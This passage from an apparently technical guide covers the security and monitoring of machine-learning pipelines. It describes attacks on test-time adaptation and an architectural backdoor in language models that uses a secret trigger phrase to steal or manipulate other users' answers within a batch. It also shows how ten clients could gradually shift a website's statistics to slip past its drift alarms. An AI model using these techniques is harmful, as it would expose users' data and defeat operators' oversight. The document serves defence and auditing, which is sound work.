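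The table shows error rates at the highest severity, first without an attack and then under the most damaging attack tested, with the malicious batches spread evenly over time. CoTTA and ROID are methods that adapt more cautiously.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.8% | 46.2% | 82.1% |
| TENT | 19.7% → 73.9% | 60.3% → 92.1% | 63.5% → 78.0% |
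| CoTTA | 16.5% → 18.3% | 32.1% → 32.8% | 63.0% → 68.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% → 19.1% | 29.1% → 32.3% | 53.4% → 59.9% |

CoTTA and ROID made fewer errors under attack than the model without adaptation made when there was no attack. Even TENT did so on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-100-C, however, TENT was harmful without any attacker, because its adjustments accumulated over a long series of changing conditions. The error rate also depends on the share of inputs that attackers supply. When they supplied a tenth, TENT's error rate on CIFAR-10-C under the worst attack was 39.2%, still slightly below the rate without adaptation.

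Su and colleagues then added protections one at a time to a simple method like TENT. Under the attack that had caused a 73.9% error rate, ignoring uncertain inputs when updating the model reduced the rate to 35.9%. Requiring consistent answers for altered copies of each image reduced it to 20.1%, and averaging the model's parameters over time reduced it to 19.8%. Hiding the service's answers from attackers would protect it less, because an attack computed only on the original model still caused a 63% error rate with TENT.

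They conclude that earlier work may have overstated the danger, but their experiment differs from that of Wu and colleagues in more than the attacker's knowledge. They put malicious inputs in separate batches between the honest ones, so the attack could affect honest inputs only through lasting changes to the model. Wu and colleagues put both kinds in the same batch, where malicious inputs immediately affect the statistics used to normalise the honest ones. Good results for CoTTA and ROID with separate batches are therefore weak evidence of how they would perform with mixed ones.

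Later attackers found other ways to work with less knowledge. *R.I.P* (2024) presents an attack that makes a continually adapting model collapse. The attacker needs no access to the model's parameters, its original training data or other users' inputs. This aim is cruder than forcing a chosen answer, but it makes the model useless for every user.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) returned to shared batches. The attacker knows the original model but neither the adaptation method nor anyone else's inputs, and therefore practises on random mixtures of their own images so that the malicious ones work in many different batches. The attack affects only images that carry a chosen mark, such as a sticker on an object that the victim photographs. Across five adaptation methods and two kinds of mark, 67 to 97% of the marked images received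 the attacker's chosen label, compared with less than 4% without an attack. The overall distribution of predicted labels hardly changed, so an operator who watched only for a sudden excess of one label would probably miss the attack.

An attacker therefore doesn't have to see other people's inputs. But this attacker has to get the mark into the victim's image and get the malicious images into the same batch, and the operator can control which images share a batch.

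### Models that mix users by design

The attacks described so far work on an unmodified model. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who alters the model's structure before the operator installs it, for instance while converting it to another file format. The attacker adds a few operations that check whether a prompt begins with a secret phrase and, if it does, copy data from one position in the batch to another.

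The attacker can then receive the answer meant for another user, or replace that user's answer with their own. Both attacks work every time, because they only copy memory. A third variant pushes the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, for example to make it repeat the other user's question. With the best choice of layer, this succeeded in 93 to 100% of tests on three language models, against 5 to 8% for the unaltered models. Attackers can easily spy on whoever shares their batch, but they don't control who that is, so targeting a particular person is hard.

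Küchler and colleagues also wrote a program that can prove a model free of such mixing. It gives each user's input a number and follows these numbers through every operation. For each intermediate value, it records only the lowest and highest numbers among the inputs that could have influenced it. If the two numbers differ, the value may depend on more than one user. If every output depends only on its own user, one user's data cannot leak to another through the model's operations, though it could still leak through timing or the surrounding server software.

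The program proved 361 of 1,680 public model files safe and found mixing in 269. It reached neither verdict on the other 1,050 because it needs fixed data sizes and a rule for every operation in the model. Each proof holds only for the input size tested, so whoever runs the model has to check every size in use.

Nobody had tampered with the 269 models. They used dynamic quantisation, which saves computation by rounding activations to 256 levels between a minimum and a maximum, and both limits came from the whole batch. This is min-max scaling, and it has the weakness described in the previous section. If one user's activation stretches the range to 0–1,000, the levels are 3.92 apart, and other users' activations of 2, 3 and 5 all become 3.92. Küchler and colleagues think this would be difficult to exploit. Computing the limits separately for each input, or fixing them in advance, solves the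 problem.

The same check would reject a model that normalises with the statistics of the current batch, because the mean combines everyone's inputs. Layer normalisation, common in language models, passes because it computes its mean and spread within a single input.

### Choosing which statistics to use

The batch of four shows what each choice does to the last activation:

| Statistics | Clear conditions | Fog halves all activations | The 1 becomes 50 |
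|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 1.52 | −0.17 | 1.52 |
| Current batch | 1.52 | 1.52 | −0.49 |
| 60% stored, 40% current | 1.52 | 0.24 | −0.21 |
| Median and median absolute deviation | 1.69 | 1.69 | 0.45 |
| Current, with the attacker in another batch | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.34 |

For the fourth row, the median absolute deviation is multiplied by 1.48, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data.

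Stored statistics are the safest default when a batch contains inputs from unrelated users. If conditions change slowly, the operator can refit the statistics on reviewed data. Recomputing them from incoming data is worth considering only if tests on recent inputs show a substantial loss of accuracy and the change is too quick or too varied for refitting.

Mixing stored and current statistics limits the attacker's influence in proportion to the current share, but a large enough outlier can overcome this limit, as the third row shows. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-C fell only when the stored share exceeded 60%. They also used only stored statistics in the last few layers, where the attack had its greatest effect. With 10% malicious images, the two measures together reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to about 50%. For models trained on adversarial examples, a 60%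 stored share alone reduced it to about 20%. More malicious images could raise these rates again.

Robust estimates work less well in practice than they appear to in the table. When Nguyen and Nguyen replaced the mean with a median, their attack still succeeded about 80% of the time, although they had computed the malicious images on a model with ordinary means. Many moderate changes can still shift a median. Averaging the model's parameters over time cut the success rate to about 13%, but blurring, cropping or flipping the malicious images raised it to 41%. The attackers had not tailored the images to this defence.

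Batching each user's inputs separately means that users no longer share statistics. The operator must also keep any adjusted parameters separate, or damage from one user will reach the next. Keeping separate parameters is practical for methods that change only γ and β, which are a tiny part of the model. However, users with few inputs give poor estimates of the statistics. With a single activation, the mean equals the activation, so the normalised value is always 0. Mixing in stored statistics, which was originally proposed for small batches, helps with this problem.

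Separating batches by account does not always keep an outsider's input away from legitimate ones. A company may submit all its incoming mail attachments through one account, and a roadside camera photographs whatever people put in front of it, yet the service treats each as a single user. The operator therefore has to separate inputs by who can influence them, as recorded in the inventory, and use stored statistics where that is impossible.

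## Testing and monitoring the whole path from input to decision

Even with a reliable decoder, resizer and scaler, a system can make wrong decisions if the training and live pipelines combine them differently. The basic test for this training-serving mismatch is to run the same raw inputs through both pipelines and compare the feature vectors.

### Comparing the two pipelines

The website's operator saves the requests of a few hundred clients exactly as they arrived, then runs both the training code and the live code on them to compute requests per minute, r, and bytes per request, b. Whole numbers such as r should match exactly. For fractions, the operator can use the weights to set a tolerance. An error of 2 in b changes the score by only 0.01, so smaller differences rarely matter. If the operator also compares the parsed fields and the scaled features, they can trace a mismatch to the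 first step where the results differ.

Comparing only the decisions would miss errors that change a client's score without changing the decision. If the live counter reports requests per second, the average client's score falls from −2 to −5.9, but the website admits it either way. The sample therefore needs clients on both sides of the boundary. It also needs awkward inputs, such as requests without a length, compressed requests and two requests sent together.

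Some mismatches depend on timing. Training code usually reads complete logs, so it counts requests over the whole minute. If the live code scores the busy client after 30 seconds, it counts only 25 of the client's 50 requests. The score is then 0.2·25 + 0.005·700 − 8.5 = 0, and the website admits the client. Replaying saved requests may not reveal this mismatch. The operator can instead log the feature vector behind each live decision, recompute a sample of these vectors overnight from the stored requests, and compare the two versions.

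Using the same preprocessing code in training and deployment removes many mismatches. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) states that shared code guarantees identical transformations. Chen, Lowe and Zinn (2026) took this approach in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification*, which describes a model that recognises 394 variants of web fonts. They report that a mismatch had "silently hurt earlier versions" until they made every route to the model use the same padding, resizing and normalisation. They also rebuilt the set of fonts in that version, so their accuracy figures don't show how much this fix contributed.

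The guarantee is weaker if the two computers have different library versions, settings or hardware. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), a speed comparison of image-preparation libraries, requested bilinear resizing without anti-aliasing from several of them. In one of these tests, the libraries could still crop and round differently, and one program resized the whole image if none of ten candidate crops fitted. Moving preprocessing from a CPU to a GPU therefore requires a new comparison.

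Matching vectors can still be wrong if both pipelines share a fault, as with the badly measured flows in CICIDS2017. To find such faults, the operator needs an independent measurement, such as the server's own byte count.

### What a mismatch costs

In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) applied a model trained on ultrasound images from hospital machines to images from a $1,350 handheld probe. The model expects landscape images, but the handheld images were portrait. Direct resizing squeezed each image into the expected shape, which shrank the head more than twice as much in height as in width. Padding shrank the image evenly and filled the empty space with zeros.

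| Images and preparation | Average error in head circumference |
|---|---|
| Hospital images | 2.34 mm |
| Handheld images, direct resizing | 49.45 mm |
| Handheld images, padding | 16.59 mm |
| Handheld images, padding, then a second pass on a crop around the head | 16.12 mm |

The average circumference was 312 mm, so the error was about 16% with direct resizing and 5% with padding. Gao and colleagues attribute about a third of the gap between hospital and handheld images to preprocessing, but by their figures padding removes 33 of the 47 mm, or about 70%. Some of the remaining error comes from the reference values, which sonographers measured on hospital machines. Even a person's tracing of the handheld images differed from those values by 10.44 mm on average. The study covers only 18 images from one clinic, but the difference between the methods is large and is an average over five separately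 trained copies of the model.

The hospital images all have the proportions the model expects, so direct resizing and padding give the same result, and a test on those images could not have exposed the problem. Testers therefore need inputs with other proportions, even if the training data contains none.

For models that mark positions in an image, a few oblong images are enough to test whether the pipeline stretches or pads its input. *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (2026), a paper on outlining objects, compares where an object's centre lands after stretching and after padding. If the pipeline turns an image 2,048 pixels wide and 1,024 high into a square of 1,024 × 1,024, a point a quarter of the way down lands in row 256 after stretching and row 384 after padding. With a square image, both methods put the point in the same row.

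An overall score can hide the damage. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen fake image above a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. One detector uses an autoencoder network to compress and rebuild an image, then measures how much the image changes, since generated images tend to change less. Zhou and Wang either resized the shorter side of each image to 512 pixels or kept the original resolution.

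| Source of the fakes | Resized to 512 | Original resolution |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.911 | 0.528 |
| Midjourney | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| All seven generators | 0.825 | 0.785 |

Changing only the preprocessing lowered the AUROC for BigGAN by 0.38, from good to barely better than guessing, while the overall AUROC fell by only 0.04. Each generator's AUROC is based on 100 fakes, so small differences between generators mean little. AUROC also measures only how well a detector ranks images, so these figures don't show how many errors it would make at a fixed threshold.

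The test images were also mismatched, because the real ones came from JPEG files and the fakes from PNG files. One version of the detector seemed to improve from 0.740 to 0.762 when Zhou and Wang compressed all the images heavily, but half of this improvement disappeared when they first saved every image as a JPEG of the same quality. Testers who collect harmless and malicious inputs from different places should likewise give both the same file history before testing.

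The number of resizing steps can also change a classifier's output. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, shrank 50 photographs from 2,047 to 255 pixels with several libraries, both in one step and in five. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, assigned different labels to the one-step and five-step versions in 2% of cases with Pillow's Lanczos scaling and in 34% with scikit-image's cubic scaling. These figures don't measure differences between libraries. Random noise of the same strength changed at least as many labels on average, which suggests that the classifier is sensitive to small changes in general. Shocher did not measure which label was correct.

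The result still matters for an application that makes a preview, shrinks it to a thumbnail and sends the thumbnail to the model. A comparison of the two pipelines has to start from the file the user uploaded, or it will miss these steps.

### Attacking the pipeline instead of the model

Agreement tests use inputs not designed to cause trouble. For an attack test, the tester should start with raw inputs, as an outsider would. A tester who sends feature vectors straight to the web classifier would not discover that the busy client can get in by inventing sender addresses, because the vector contains no addresses.

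Ignoring preprocessing can also make an attack look harder than it is. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, studied attackers who submit images and see only the resulting labels. These attackers change an image slightly, check whether the label changes and use the result to choose the next change. A single preprocessing step in front of the classifier made leading attacks of this kind up to seven times less effective.

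This is weak protection, because the attacks fail by wasting effort on changes that never reach the classifier. If the pipeline crops an image, changes near its edges have no effect. If it rounds brightness to whole numbers, raising a pixel from 100 to 100.4 has no effect. Attackers who know the preprocessing can avoid such changes. Sitawarin and colleagues built attacks that do this, and they outperform attacks that ignore the preprocessing.

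A tester could make the same mistake with the web classifier. If the website treats every r above 60 as 60, lowering a client's rate from 200 to 100 requests a minute at 700 bytes each leaves the score at 7. The tester may conclude that sending fewer requests doesn't help an attacker. Someone who knows about the cap would start below it. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating the robustness of the entire system.

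Internal testers can read the preprocessing settings, but for a commercial model they have to infer them, as an attacker would. Sitawarin and colleagues developed a method for finding out which preprocessing steps a service uses. For image sizes, Hu and colleagues use a consistency check. The tester sends each image unchanged and then again after resizing it to each of two candidate sizes. Resizing to the size that the service uses anyway should disturb the answers less. The tester counts only the images for which exactly one candidate reproduces the original answer, and computes

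z = (Y_a − Y_b) / √(Y_a + Y_b)

where Y_a and Y_b are the numbers of wins for the two sizes. Hu and colleagues accept a candidate if z exceeds about 3.09, which would happen by chance once in 1,000 tests if both sizes were equally consistent. With 30 wins against 8, z is 3.57 and the tester can decide. With 20 against 10 it is 1.83, so the tester needs more images. An operator can repeat the check regularly, because a provider that changes its resizing also makes earlier attack tests out of date.

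Hu and colleagues also showed that someone who knows the preprocessing can make an image that manipulates one model but doesn't affect another that uses different preprocessing. A test on a substitute model is therefore informative only if the substitute prepares its inputs the same way.

An attack test also has to be adaptive, meaning the tester knows the defence and designs the attack around it. According to *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, most existing image-scaling defences were ineffective against the 2022 attack by Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, which combines scaling with adversarial examples.

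Comparing two resizers is another defence that needs an adaptive test. Cakiroglu and colleagues took ten pairs of different images that became identical under one resizing method, and the images in each pair stayed different under every other method they tried. An operator could resize each image in two ways and look for conflicting answers. But if both methods halve the width and height, the two small images together have only half as many pixels as the original. Some different originals must then become identical under both methods. Nobody has shown that such a pair can differ in a way that matters to people, so an adaptive tester should look for one.

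When an attack fails, the tester should run it again as a control, with no limit on how much the input may change. Getting the opposite decision should then be easy, so if the attack still fails, its code is probably faulty. The test report should state what the tester knew, how many attempts each success took and which inputs the tester used. Old attacks, including files found by guided fuzzing, are worth rerunning after every update, but they only check that known vulnerabilities are still fixed.

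### Checking live features

In operation, software can check every feature vector before it reaches the classifier. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Google, argues for such checks because errors in the input data can cancel out any gain in speed or accuracy. It also argues that developers should treat training and live data as production assets as important as the algorithm.

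For the website, the checks might look like this:

| Check | Rule | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | r is a whole number and b is finite | A declared length of "nan" | A false but ordinary length |
| Unit | r times b equals the server's own byte count | Requests per second | An error in the server's count |
| Range | r is at least 1 and b at least the shortest possible request | Negative lengths | One client using two addresses |
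| Missing values | The share of requests without a length stays near its usual level | A parser that stops reading lengths | One client that omits its lengths |
| Feature count | Exactly two features, r and then b | Duplicate entries in the feature list | Two values stored under each other's names |
| Drift | Mean, median and spread stay near a reference | Ten clients with r = 2,000 | Small changes spread over many days |

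The unit error breaks three of these rules for the busy client. The client's rate of 0.833 is not a whole number, it is below 1, and multiplying it by 700 gives 583 bytes instead of 35,000. These checks catch the error with the first such client, before it changes any average.

False alarms are a problem for these checks too. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, developed for a large technology company, that raised precision, the share of alarms that point to real errors, by a factor of 2.1 on average. If precision rose from 20% to 42%, for instance, staff would investigate about 1.4 false alarms for each real one instead of 4.

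Where the model runs also affects what an operator can monitor. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, distinguishes models that applications reach over a network, models on a managed platform and models embedded in an application. If the application runs on a user's phone, the user controls the device that computes and reports the features, so the operator can't fully trust the log.

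### Setting a drift alarm

Drift is a change in the distribution of live data over time. An average also varies by chance from one day to the next, and the standard error measures by how much. For the mean of r over 1,000 clients it is

10 / √1,000 = 0.316

A common rule raises an alarm when the mean is more than three standard errors from its reference value, which is 0.95 here. Chance alone would cause this about once in 370 checks. The table shows three events and the busy client's probability of abuse, p, if the website refits its scaler on the affected data.

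| Event | Mean of r | Shift in standard errors | Median | Standard deviation | p after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0.993 |
| Counter reports requests per second | 0.33 | −62 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.993 |
| Ten extra clients with r = 2,000 | 39.6 | +62 | 20.1 | 196 | 0.29 |
| Ten extra clients with r = 60 | 20.4 | +1.25 | 20.1 | 10.7 | 0.989 |

The unit error and the ten extreme clients shift the mean equally far, but the median distinguishes them because it drops sharply when every value is wrong and hardly moves when only a few are. The ten clients with r = 60 leave the mean well within its limit, but they do little damage, since the website still blocks the busy client. The standard deviation is more sensitive to them. If r is normally distributed, the standard error of the standard deviation is 10/√2,000 = 0.224, so the rise to 10.7 is 3.2 standard errors,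 just enough to set off an alarm.

An alarm should not trigger a refit automatically. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) describes a system that retrains its models and updates its reference distributions when drift is significant. This suits legitimate changes in the data, but it also lets whoever caused the alarm influence the new model. With the ten extreme clients, the refit would let the busy client in, and the new reference mean of 39.6 would prevent an alarm the next day. The system does keep every version, so staff can trace the change and restore an earlier one.

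An automatic refit would also hide the unit error, because the scores would be correct until someone repaired the counter. After the repair, a client with one request per minute would have z_r = (1 − 0.333) / 0.167 = 4. The website would then block every client, even one that sent a single very short request.

The standard error is only a starting point for the limit. A holiday sale might raise the mean from 20 to 21, a change of more than three standard errors. With a million clients a day, the standard error is 0.01, so ordinary variation would raise an alarm almost every day. In a pipeline with 200 independent features, chance alone would cause about one false alarm every two days. Operators should therefore base limits on the usual differences between comparable days and count how many decisions a change would affect.

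The same arithmetic helps in testing a new version of the extraction code. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* describes two kinds of gradual release. In a shadow deployment, the new version processes live inputs and logs its results, but the old version still makes the decisions. The unit error would appear with the first client, since one version reports 50 and the other 0.833. In a canary release, the new version makes the decisions for a small share of the traffic, so the two versions process different clients and the operator has to compare averages. With ten clients, the standard error is 3.16, and the unit error still shifts the mean by 6.2 standard errors.

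A patient attacker can get past an alarm that compares each refit only with the previous one, just as they can get past the cap on change per refit. Suppose the alarm allows the mean to move by 0.95 a night and checks nothing else. Ten clients can then each send 116 requests a minute on the first night and raise that rate by about 96 on each following night. By the sixth refit they send 595 each, the standard deviation is 58 and the website admits the busy client. If a second alarm limits growth in the standard deviation to 6.7% a night, which is three standard errors at the start, the same ten clients need 25 refits.

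Like the cap, both alarms should use the last approved version as their reference. The busy client's score then stays at or above about 4.4. The attacker can still raise the limit for clients with 700-byte requests from 25 to about 26.3 requests a minute. Each approval sets a new reference and lets the attacker repeat the step, so reviewers should also compare the statistics with those from several months earlier.

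### Choosing a fallback

When a check fails, the website still has to answer the client. Each option has a cost:

| Fallback | Cost | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Harmless clients lose access, and attackers who can cause the fault can lock them out | Single malformed inputs |
| Allow | Abusive clients get in, and attackers have a reason to cause the fault | Low-risk pages with a separate rate limit |
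| Use the last good version | Its statistics may be outdated, and it may contain security holes that the new version closed | Faults after an update or refit |
| Ask a person | Delay and wages, and attackers can flood the queue | Rare decisions with serious consequences |

If q is the share of abusive clients among those affected, C_a the cost of admitting an abusive client and C_h the cost of turning away a harmless one, blocking is cheaper than allowing when

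q · C_a > (1 − q) · C_h

If a fault affects everyone and 5% of clients are abusive, blocking is better than admitting only if C_a is more than 19 times C_h. Among clients that declare a length of "nan", perhaps 90% are abusive, so blocking is better if C_a is more than a ninth of C_h. The website should therefore have one fallback for a single bad input and another for a fault in the whole system. It also has to choose both explicitly, because a default score can admit or block everyone by accident, as in the Cloudflare outage.

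Rolling back to the last good version works well if an update caused the fault. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* lists rapid rollback among the ways companies compensate for the limits of pre-release testing. Application code, data pipelines and models have to stay consistent with one another, so the operator should roll back everything that changed together. A rollback doesn't help if the raw inputs have changed, for instance because a new proxy writes the sender's address in another format.

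Human review has limited capacity. If the website refers 1% of its 1,000 daily clients to a person and each case takes three minutes, review takes half an hour a day. If a fault refers all 1,000, review takes 50 hours a day.

The website can reject single malformed requests and restore the last approved version after a system-wide fault. Until that version is running, the server can apply its own simple limit, such as 60 requests a minute per connection. Staff should cause each kind of fault on purpose in a test system and check which decision the client receives, because the code for these cases rarely runs otherwise.

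### Evidence an auditor should ask for

| Evidence | What the auditor should look for |
|---|---|
| Inventory of routes | Every feature, label and setting has a named writer and a check |
| Comparison of training and live features | The same raw inputs, awkward cases included, and a repeat after the last change of library or hardware |
| Samples of what the classifier receives | The final pixels, sound samples or cleaned text, saved after the last preprocessing step |
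| List of decoders and parsers | Indirect dependencies, exact versions and the limits of each sandbox |
| Tests with NaN, infinity and missing values | The decision the deployed system made in each case |
| Signed package of classifier and fitted statistics | Feature order, units, caps, fitting period and version of the extraction code |
| Refit log | Who started and approved each refit, which decisions changed and how far the statistics have moved in total |
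| Rules for shared batches | Which users' inputs can affect one another, if the model recomputes its statistics |
| Attack test report | A tester who knew the defences and started from raw inputs, with the number of attempts and successes |
| Alarm log | The reference version, the limits, the number of false alarms and what staff did about each real one |
| Fallback rehearsal | The date, the decision that clients received and the time it took to restore normal service |
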